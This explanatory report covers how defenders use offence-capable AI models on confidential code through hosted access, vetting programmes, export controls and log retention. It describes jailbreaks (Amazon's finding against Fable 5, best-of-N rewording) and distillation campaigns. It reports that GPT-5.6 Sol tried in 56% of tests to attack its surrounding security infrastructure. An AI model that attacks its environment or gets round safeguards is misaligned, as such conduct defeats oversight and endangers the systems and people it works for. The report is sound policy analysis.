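# How security teams can use offence-capable AI models on confidential code without receiving the weights

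## Why defenders want a strong model close to their code, and why neither side will hand over what it holds

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider crash it, read its data or take control of it. An exploit is the input or code that takes advantage of the mistake. Only a small pool of specialists used to be able to find serious vulnerabilities and write exploits for them, but in 2026 several general-purpose AI models do much of both jobs with little human help. Attackers can use these offence-capable models, and so can security teams at banks, hospitals, power companies, software makers and government agencies, who have to find the flaws first and fix them.

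Many of those teams cannot use hosted access, the usual arrangement, in which the model runs on machines belonging to its maker (the provider) or the provider's cloud partner and the customer sends it text over a network. Laws, contracts or secrecy rules often forbid a team to send source code to an outside company. Such a team would rather have the model on-premises, on machines it controls. Some teams work on air-gapped networks, which have no link to the outside. The provider does not want to hand over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a readable copy can run the model without the provider. Companies and governments have offered, tried or ended up with seven arrangements between these positions. They range from hosted access for vetted customers, where the provider keeps the most control, to open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download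 and run.

### How an AI agent scans code

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, opening files, running commands, reading the results and choosing the next step. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested a model it had held back from general release. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container, an isolated software environment, with no internet connection. They gave the agent a one-paragraph prompt essentially asking it to find a security vulnerability. The agent read the code, identified possible flaws, and ran the program to check each guess, adding debugging code where that helped. It then reported either that it had found no bug or that it had found one, with steps to reproduce it and a proof of concept, a small working demonstration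 of the exploit. A defender can then have the agent draft a patch.

Agents given the same instruction would tend to find the same bug, so the researchers had the model rank every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file of constants gets a 1, and a file that checks logins or parses raw data from the internet gets a 5. They gave each agent a different file, starting with the highest-ranked. A final agent read the reports and filtered out bugs that were real but trivial. Human experts then checked the most serious ones and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports.

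### How good the models are

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announces a programme giving vetted defenders hosted access to Mythos Preview, reports that the model found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, which is known for its security. Mythos Preview was also much better at writing exploits than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Opus turned flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Carlini and colleagues counted 181 successes for Mythos Preview on the same flaws.

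These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model and had to withhold most of the details behind them. Outsiders have confirmed part of its account. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports an improvement over earlier models, most clearly in simulated multi-stage attacks. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by the independent research group Epoch AI, treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

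It is unclear whether Mythos Preview is better than earlier models at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of high and critical vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May. But Anthropic had just committed up to $100 million in free usage, so the organisations may have been searching harder. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the newer model's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and ranking flaws better. A model that can write a working exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real, which saves a security team a lot of reading.

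People also disagree about whether these abilities were a surprise. A speaker for the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind *The AI Security Landscape*, says they follow a long-standing trend and are not an unexpected jump. This is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, because a model can arrive seven months ahead of a trend that was already rising steeply.

AI models have continued to get better at carrying out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity in September, the first of its models to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic reports in its November product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, that its Mythos 5.2 model scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a test of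 attacks carried out from start to finish, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1.

### What leaves the building

Suppose a bank runs such a scan with a hosted model. The container can sit on the bank's own machines, but the model runs on the provider's, so the agent has to send the provider everything it reads. That includes the source code and the output from compiling and running the program, which can reveal compiler settings, library versions, folder names, error messages and perhaps a password that somebody left in a configuration file. The model also writes its findings on the provider's machines, so a list of the bank's unpatched flaws, with working demonstrations, exists there before anyone at the bank has read it.

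That list can be more sensitive than the code, because a thief who has it can start exploiting the flaws at once, without searching for them, and can continue until the bank has patched them. Anthropic's caution with its findings gives some idea of the danger. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the team had found. For some of the others, the team released only cryptographic hashes, short strings that let the researchers prove later that they knew about the flaws, without revealing them now. Their timetable allows up to 135 days between telling a maintainer about a flaw and publishing the details.

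Having a model read the bank's entire codebase once is cheap, even though the codebase is large. Models process text in tokens, which are pieces of a few characters each. If the bank has 5 million lines of code and a line averages about 10 tokens (an assumption, since the figure varies by programming language), the codebase contains about 50 million tokens. Anthropic lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens, so one complete reading costs about $400.

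A scan costs far more than that because agents read the same material many times. An agent assigned to one file has to open others to see how they call it. The model also keeps no memory between requests, so the agent's software resubmits the whole conversation at every step. If an agent works for 40 steps and adds 2,000 tokens at each, the conversation ends at 80,000 tokens, but the software has submitted a total of 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40), or 1.64 million. At the full price, that input would cost about $13.

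Providers charge less for repeated text. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for text its machines have already processed and cached, which brings the same agent's input cost down to about $1. It cut this price by 75% in September, which should make long-running agents cheaper to operate, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The saving depends on the provider's machines keeping the bank's code, in processed form, between steps.

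Finding a flaw also depends on luck. Anthropic ran its agents about a thousand times on OpenBSD for a total of under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. If the bank's code sits in 10,000 files of 500 lines, and each file gets one run at $20, the total is $200,000, five hundred times the cost of a single reading. Prices have since dropped from $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview to $8 and $40 for the current models. The same work might now cost around $64,000, if Anthropic based its OpenBSD figure on list prices. The bank can save more by skipping the lowest-ranked files, but its code would still cross the network many times.

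### Why weights are different from an account

A provider can close a customer's account quickly, but it cannot recall weights it has handed over. Anyone with a readable copy can duplicate it, run it on any sufficiently powerful hardware and keep it for good. Some providers may add a weight watermark, a hidden mark that lets the owner recognise a copy and, if each customer's mark differs, work out whose copy leaked.

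A copy of the weights also comes without most of the safeguards. OpenAI describes several layers of protection against misuse: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that screen traffic, and later detection and disruption of abuse. Only the refusals are part of the weights, and anyone who holds a copy can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable, which anyone can use, and Mythos, which is for approved organisations, as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a thief who took the weights of either would have the model behind both.

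Capability can therefore spread through copied weights, so providers guard them. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stronger protection of model weights among OpenAI's rules for work with Astra. In written testimony to a House select committee, Mahmood lists old-fashioned theft and espionage alongside newer methods of taking American AI.

Attackers can also misuse a model without copying it, by signing up under a false name, stealing a customer's login, or claiming to own a system that belongs to someone else. They also need less skill than they once did. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a way to run code on a remote system, and had a working exploit by morning. The blogger foxphilip notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report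 treated cyber risk as largely hypothetical in 2025, while its 2026 edition covers real incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level actors.

Capability also spreads through distillation, which Toner (2026) described to the Senate Judiciary Committee as prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another. Toner cites Anthropic's report that three Chinese firms had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million such interactions. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, partly through grey-market proxies and bulk subscriptions that teams of developers shared.

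The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the allegations. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although those models came out in August and September 2025. A White House memo, which the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) covered in April, acknowledges that distilled copies fall short of the originals, but adds that their makers can strip out the security protocols.

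It is uncertain whether distillation transfers hacking skill. The NSA's press release, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, links distillation to stronger Chinese cyberattack capabilities. The agencies list more ordinary skills for DeepSeek and Moonshot: software engineering, mathematics, legal work and agentic functions. But Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that the ability emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A company that distils those general skills could plausibly gain some of the hacking ability too.

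Providers trying to stop distillation can mistake defenders for distillers. The agencies advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage and for enterprise-scale traffic. A bank that signs up and sets thousands of agents to work on its code would show both signs. The agencies also recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and cannot know it. In a security scan, worse answers may leave flaws unreported.

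### What the provider needs to see

Misuse monitoring is the automatic or human review of a model's use to catch attacks, stolen accounts or misbehaviour by the model. It is hard to do without reading the text that users exchange with the model. A request to find a vulnerability in a program reads the same whether the sender owns the program or wants to break into it, and an attacker can split a job into requests that each look harmless.

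Anthropic gave reasons of this sort in June 2026, when it began to keep all prompts and answers for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days. It wanted the data so that it could catch novel attacks, abuse spread over many requests, and new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Forrester explained to its clients in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that the rule overrode existing contracts for zero data retention, under which a provider keeps no prompts or answers after a request is done. For a bank, the rule meant that a description of its unfixed flaws could sit in another company's storage for a month. Anthropic has since changed the terms for some customers.

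Models that refuse harmful requests more reliably would reduce the need for monitoring, but they have not removed it. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and an attacker can make repeated attempts.

Providers also monitor their models for harmful actions that no user requested. OpenAI gave its models very hard exploit-writing tasks in a simulated environment where they could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack it in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, but OpenAI still runs monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task midway. A defender who ran a model of this kind on an air-gapped network would have to monitor it without the provider's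 help.

The central conflict is that a provider cannot catch misuse without seeing how the model is used, but seeing this gives it the code the customer wants to keep confidential.

Some of the arrangements use hardware to try to ease the conflict. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware shields from the machine's operator. Confidential computing means running software inside enclaves, so that data and weights stay protected while in use. Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the software running in an enclave. Key release means giving an enclave the key to encrypted weights or data only after checking its attestation. In principle, a bank could then send its code to the provider, or the provider could send its weights to the bank, without the host being able to read them. But an enclave that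 hides a bank's code from the provider would also hide an attacker's work, unless some of the monitoring runs inside the enclave.

Three criteria help in comparing the arrangements: leak risk, auditability and adoption. Leak risk covers what can escape (source code, a list of flaws, the weights, or enough answers to train an imitation) and who could get it. Auditability concerns who can verify what was done, since a promise to delete logs is worth less to a customer who cannot check it. Adoption is whether organisations use the option, since even a well-designed one may still have no customers.

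## Hosted access for vetted defenders: Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both offered their most offence-capable models through hosted access, which leaves the provider with the most control. Both also vet users, so a security team has to show who it is and what it defends before it can use a model that refuses fewer requests.

### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to release the model generally. It first wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It expected other developers' models to have similar abilities before long, and hoped Project Glasswing would give defenders a head start. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other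 organisations that build or maintain critical software.

Partners could reach the model through Anthropic's own API. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Project Glasswing*, also lists the cloud services Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry. A company that already keeps its code with one of these cloud providers may find it easier to get internal approval to use the model there. None of these options helps a team that is not allowed to send code outside its organisation.

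After about six weeks, Anthropic reported that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Çıtak (2026) reports in *Anthropic finds 10,000 software flaws in first month of Project Glasswing* that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Outsiders cannot easily check the total, because companies have good reason not to publish flaws in their own products.

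More detail is available for open-source software. The Hacker News (2026) reports 6,202 candidate flaws, all rated high or critical, in more than 1,000 projects. Further analysis confirmed 1,726 of them as real, but only 1,094 of those (63%) kept a high or critical rating. That is a weaker result than the 89% exact agreement on severity that Anthropic's experts had recorded on a smaller set of reports in April. People may not have checked the other 4,476 candidates yet, so those are not necessarily false alarms.

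AI models find vulnerabilities faster than maintainers fix them, so the backlog grows as scanning continues. According to a Cloud Security Alliance summary of Anthropic's programme, maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 vulnerabilities disclosed to them, or about 6%.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that many of them supply software to other organisations and that the new group covers power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that NATO and the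 EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

Even then the programme covered only about 200 organisations, while Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. It wrote that a general release would require safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards and gave a small number of Glasswing partners Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards.

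### How a team gets Mythos now

In October 2026 Anthropic opened Mythos to a wider group through its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously covered only the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. It also began moving Glasswing members into the programme's highest tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current rules for the three tiers. All three include Mythos 5.2, the newest version, but they differ in how much security work the safeguards allow. In the table below, a red team is a group that attacks its own organisation's systems, or a client's, to test them.

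| Tier | Work it is for | Who may apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | High-risk testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

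Many of the entry requirements guard against stolen logins. A Defense Access customer must use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and must replace its API keys, the password-like strings that identify its software, at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting API keys for this tier and require a phishing-resistant login method. Red Team Access also requires background checks, organisation-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic. An organisation that exceeds its number of approved users loses access in all its workspaces until it is back under the limit.

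Applicants attest to these controls themselves, so Anthropic relies partly on their word. It asks for firmer evidence about the work. An in-house red team must name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide proof of skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test.

A team that does real defensive work can still fail vetting. According to the October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or compel an organisation to share its access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, so some of the teams with the most confidential code face the closest scrutiny.

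Anthropic applies its 30-day retention rule to Mythos users by default, but its *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that eligible programme members who already have zero data retention can keep it for now.

Since August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have also been able to run Mythos scans through Claude Security, which doesn't let them instruct the model. The user selects a code repository, and the product returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. A person has to approve every patch. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model and can steer it towards harm. A user who receives only a patch or an alert has much less opportunity to do that.

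This protects Anthropic against misuse, but it does nothing to keep the customer's code confidential. As eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* explains, customers have to connect the product to the repositories they want it to assess. A team with direct API access can keep more on its own machines, including its repository, its testing tools and the container in which the agent runs the program. It can also block the agent from opening particular folders, but whatever the agent does read is still sent to the model.

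### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access in February 2026, two months before Glasswing. Anthropic began Glasswing with a short list of organisations whose software many others depend on, while OpenAI wanted to admit as many legitimate defenders as it could, using criteria it could check automatically. According to Willison's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), individuals verify their identity by submitting a photo of a government-issued ID, which the company Persona processes. In April, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

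Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had signed up. Eight are banks or other financial firms, including Bank of America, Citi, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, which is also a Glasswing partner. So even heavily regulated companies are willing to use hosted models for security work, but the list does not show which code they send. A bank could scan only its public website and the open-source libraries it uses, and withhold the code for its payment systems.

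The April expansion also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained further to refuse legitimate security work less often. It could also help analyse compiled programs, the form in which companies usually ship software, without the source code. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the levels of access differed. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused a request to build a demonstration of an already public flaw, or offered safer help, while the same model with Trusted Access built it. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access then declined to try the demonstration on a live server, but GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead.

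OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The main benefit of moving up a level was therefore fewer refusals, and OpenAI recommended that most teams stay with GPT-5.5 and Trusted Access.

The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's group of cybersecurity products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defence, such as code review, malware analysis and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and controlled vulnerability research, and individuals cannot apply for it. Under OpenAI's published rules, GPT-6 Sol refuses fewer requests for Blue customers, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra does so only for organisations with Red approval. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, needs a separate approval on top of Red. After approval, the extra permissions stay off until an administrator turns them on,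 and in some products the user must turn them on too.

Customers may not resell Daybreak access, build it into a product or pass it on to outside users, and OpenAI refers companies that want to serve clients to a separate partner programme. Anthropic also limits its programme to internal use by default. It will approve a managed service, in which a security firm's own staff run the model on a client's code and the client sees only the finished report. It has also started accepting applications for some defensive products. A small hospital without a security team will probably use these models through such a firm, and will then have to trust both the firm and the AI developer with its code.

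### What vetting does and does not replace

Both companies vet their customers closely and still ask for more information than usual about what those customers do afterwards. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, it warned that access to permissive models might come with limits on "no-visibility uses" such as zero data retention. It was most concerned about customers who come through other companies' platforms, where OpenAI may know less about the user, the environment and the purpose. Daybreak approval still does not include zero data retention by default. A project that has zero data retention must also set up another OpenAI system, Private Safety Processing, to use GPT-6 Cyber.

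For the same reason, Anthropic limits which clouds its customers can use. By default, it requires that a person be able to review automatic safety warnings, which Amazon Bedrock does not yet support. Bedrock customers can currently join the Cyber Verification Program only if they already have an exemption from data retention. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, customers have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use, so buying the model through a cloud company does not keep their code private from Anthropic.

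Anthropic requires data retention by default in all three tiers, so a customer who moves from Defense to Red Team Access faces stricter checks on its staff and devices but the same basic rule about logs. Some customers have obtained exemptions, which let them use every model in the programme for internal work with zero data retention. A large bank is presumably better placed to get an exemption than a small clinic.

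Providers have a reason to keep monitoring users they have already vetted, because an employee may later misuse the account or somebody else may get into it. Something like this happened to Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and on documents it had seen. Anthropic opened an investigation, and SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* quotes the company's position that the breach was confined to an outside vendor's environment and affected no Anthropic systems.

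If Bloomberg's account is right, neither vetting nor monitoring kept these users out for the first two weeks. They got in through a supplier, so the vetted partners may have done nothing wrong. But the model was hosted, and nothing in the reports suggests that the users obtained the weights, so Anthropic could end their access by closing the route they used.

Vetting also gives two companies power over everyone else's security. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says access to models has become a competitive advantage alongside talent, data and infrastructure. OpenAI approves each Daybreak customer, although it says it does not think it practical or appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. One of its criteria, the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community, leaves room for judgement. Neither company guarantees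 continued access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw it at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### The order of 12 June

Defenders lost access in June 2026 because of a US government order, not because of their own conduct. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. News Times (2026), reprinting a Bloomberg story, reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

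Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time. This also cut off Americans whom the order did not cover. Anthropic's other models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Lutnick wrote in a letter that the models could end up with military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The letter did not set out the evidence. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case it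 wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected on the same day. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic wrote that applying that standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

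Anthropic's technical argument was that Fable 5 had shown no ability that other models lacked. It later reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small and much older Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. This is strong evidence that the finding was minor, although it comes from the company under the order. It does not rule out a worse jailbreak. Anthropic says that perfect resistance is probably impossible and that someone will likely find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

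Many security specialists sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted over 40 signatories on the Sunday evening, including the computer scientist Paul Vixie and the chief executive of the security firm Sophos. Two days later, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150. The signatories argued that other leading models have the same problem Amazon had flagged, and that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" (quoted in The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*).

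Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the industrial security company Nozomi Networks, similarly told SC Media that attackers ignore the policies that bind defenders. Several of these critics sell security products and had a commercial interest in getting the models back. Their argument also assumes that attackers had comparable tools. Anthropic's tests support that assumption for the tasks in the Amazon report. It is much less certain for everything Mythos 5 could do without Fable's safeguards, since Anthropic had limited that model to a small group because it was unusually capable.

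Access came back in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to named entities without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. Fortune (2026) noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government. On 30 June, the Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Glasswing members that were not among the US organisations cleared on 26 June had to wait longer, and Anthropic was still working with the government at the end of the month to restore their access.

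Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier wrongly flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before, so the settlement makes Fable somewhat less useful to defenders for ordinary work. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about jailbreaks.

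It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, because governments and developers had no agreed way to judge it. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first of these.

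A hosted model can thus become unavailable within hours, perhaps halfway through a scan, and the customer has no say in it. A hospital or power company that builds its patching around such a model needs a second one ready. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a company may need to check its data-handling rules and customer commitments before it sends the same work to a different model.

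The same control lets a provider cut off abusers as quickly as Anthropic cut off everyone in June. The provider can also repair a safeguard for all its users at once, as Anthropic did with the new classifier. A customer running its own copy in June would have kept the model, but also the old safeguards until it chose to install new ones.

### What export law would mean for a local copy

The Commerce Department issued the June order under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what US companies may send abroad. According to Harvard Law Review, the order was an "is informed" notice, which lets the department tell a single company, confidentially and in writing, that it now needs a licence for a particular activity. The department cited a provision about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but applied it to all foreign nationals.

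The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thought the models' reported abilities gave the stated risk a factual basis, but called a licence requirement of that breadth "without precedent". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress asked whether the department had carried out the interagency review and given the public notice that the law requires before officials control an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

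Whether hosted access is an export at all is also disputed. When an engineer in Toronto sends code to a model in an American data centre and receives a list of flaws, the weights do not leave that data centre. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching laws about transfers of sensitive technology to cover the mere use of a model.

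That doubt would probably matter much less for a local copy, because sending weights to another country looks far more like the transfers that export law already covers. The June letter named exports, re-exports, transfers within a country and "deemed exports", and each term would have a plain meaning for a bank with its own copy. Anthropic would export the weights by sending them to the bank's London office. The bank would re-export them by moving the copy from London to Singapore, and would transfer them within a country by handing the copy to another company in London. A deemed export happens when a foreign national in the United States gains access to controlled technology, so letting a Canadian engineer in New York work with the weights could count as one.

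The licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended on 30 June, so none of these steps would need one under that order today. But the government could send a similar notice about another model, possibly after the copy had left the country. The provider could not recall the copy, so the duty to control it would fall largely on the bank.

An American employer might handle this better than Anthropic did, because it already knows who its staff are and could block only the foreign nationals while everyone else keeps working. But at a London bank with mostly British staff, almost nobody would still be able to use the model.

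## Logs held by the customer: the 2026 dispute over data retention

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect on 9 June 2026, the day the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and applied on every platform that offered them. Businesses in regulated industries objected. By September, Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed much the same compromise, in which the customer stores the logs and the provider's software reads them there.

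### The 30-day rule

The rule applies to "covered models", which Anthropic considers a large step up in ability and more dangerous if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Fable is covered despite its extra safeguards. Customers keep their previous terms for other Claude models.

The change affected organisations with zero-retention contracts. Most users noticed nothing, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out what the affected organisations had to do. A bank using Anthropic's own platform had to turn on retention in any workspace where it wanted the new models, but could keep zero retention in its other workspaces. On Microsoft Foundry, it needed a separate Azure subscription. Customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud also had to accept retention,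 but their logs stay inside the cloud company's systems.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the logs. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in limited circumstances, such as after an automated system has flagged it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless the law requires otherwise or its systems have flagged them.

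The exception for flagged text matters to security teams because a scan of a bank's payment system is more likely to raise flags than most office work. The flagged text probably includes the bank's worst unpatched flaws. A reviewer may read this text, and Anthropic may keep it for longer.

### Why providers want to look across sessions

Anthropic's simplest example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps rewording the same forbidden request, perhaps hundreds of times, until one version gets past the safeguards. Suppose each version independently has a 1% chance of getting through. After 300 attempts, the attacker has about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Software that judges each request alone and then discards it cannot detect that the 300 attempts are related.

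But a provider can catch this without keeping the text. Under its earlier zero-retention terms, Anthropic already kept the results of its safety classifiers, and a count of blocked requests per account would reveal the pattern.

The argument for keeping the text itself is that some attacks consist of requests that each look acceptable. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. An authorised red team might also make these requests in its normal work. Monitoring across sessions can connect the requests, but it cannot establish whether the user has permission to attack the target.

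Some real attacks spread across sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a September threat report in which Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Anthropic has also seen people misuse stolen logins belonging to its business customers. A thief with a bank's login may send no single request that looks alarming, and the clearest sign may be a change in how the account is used.

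In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one. It still considered the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

### What customers objected to

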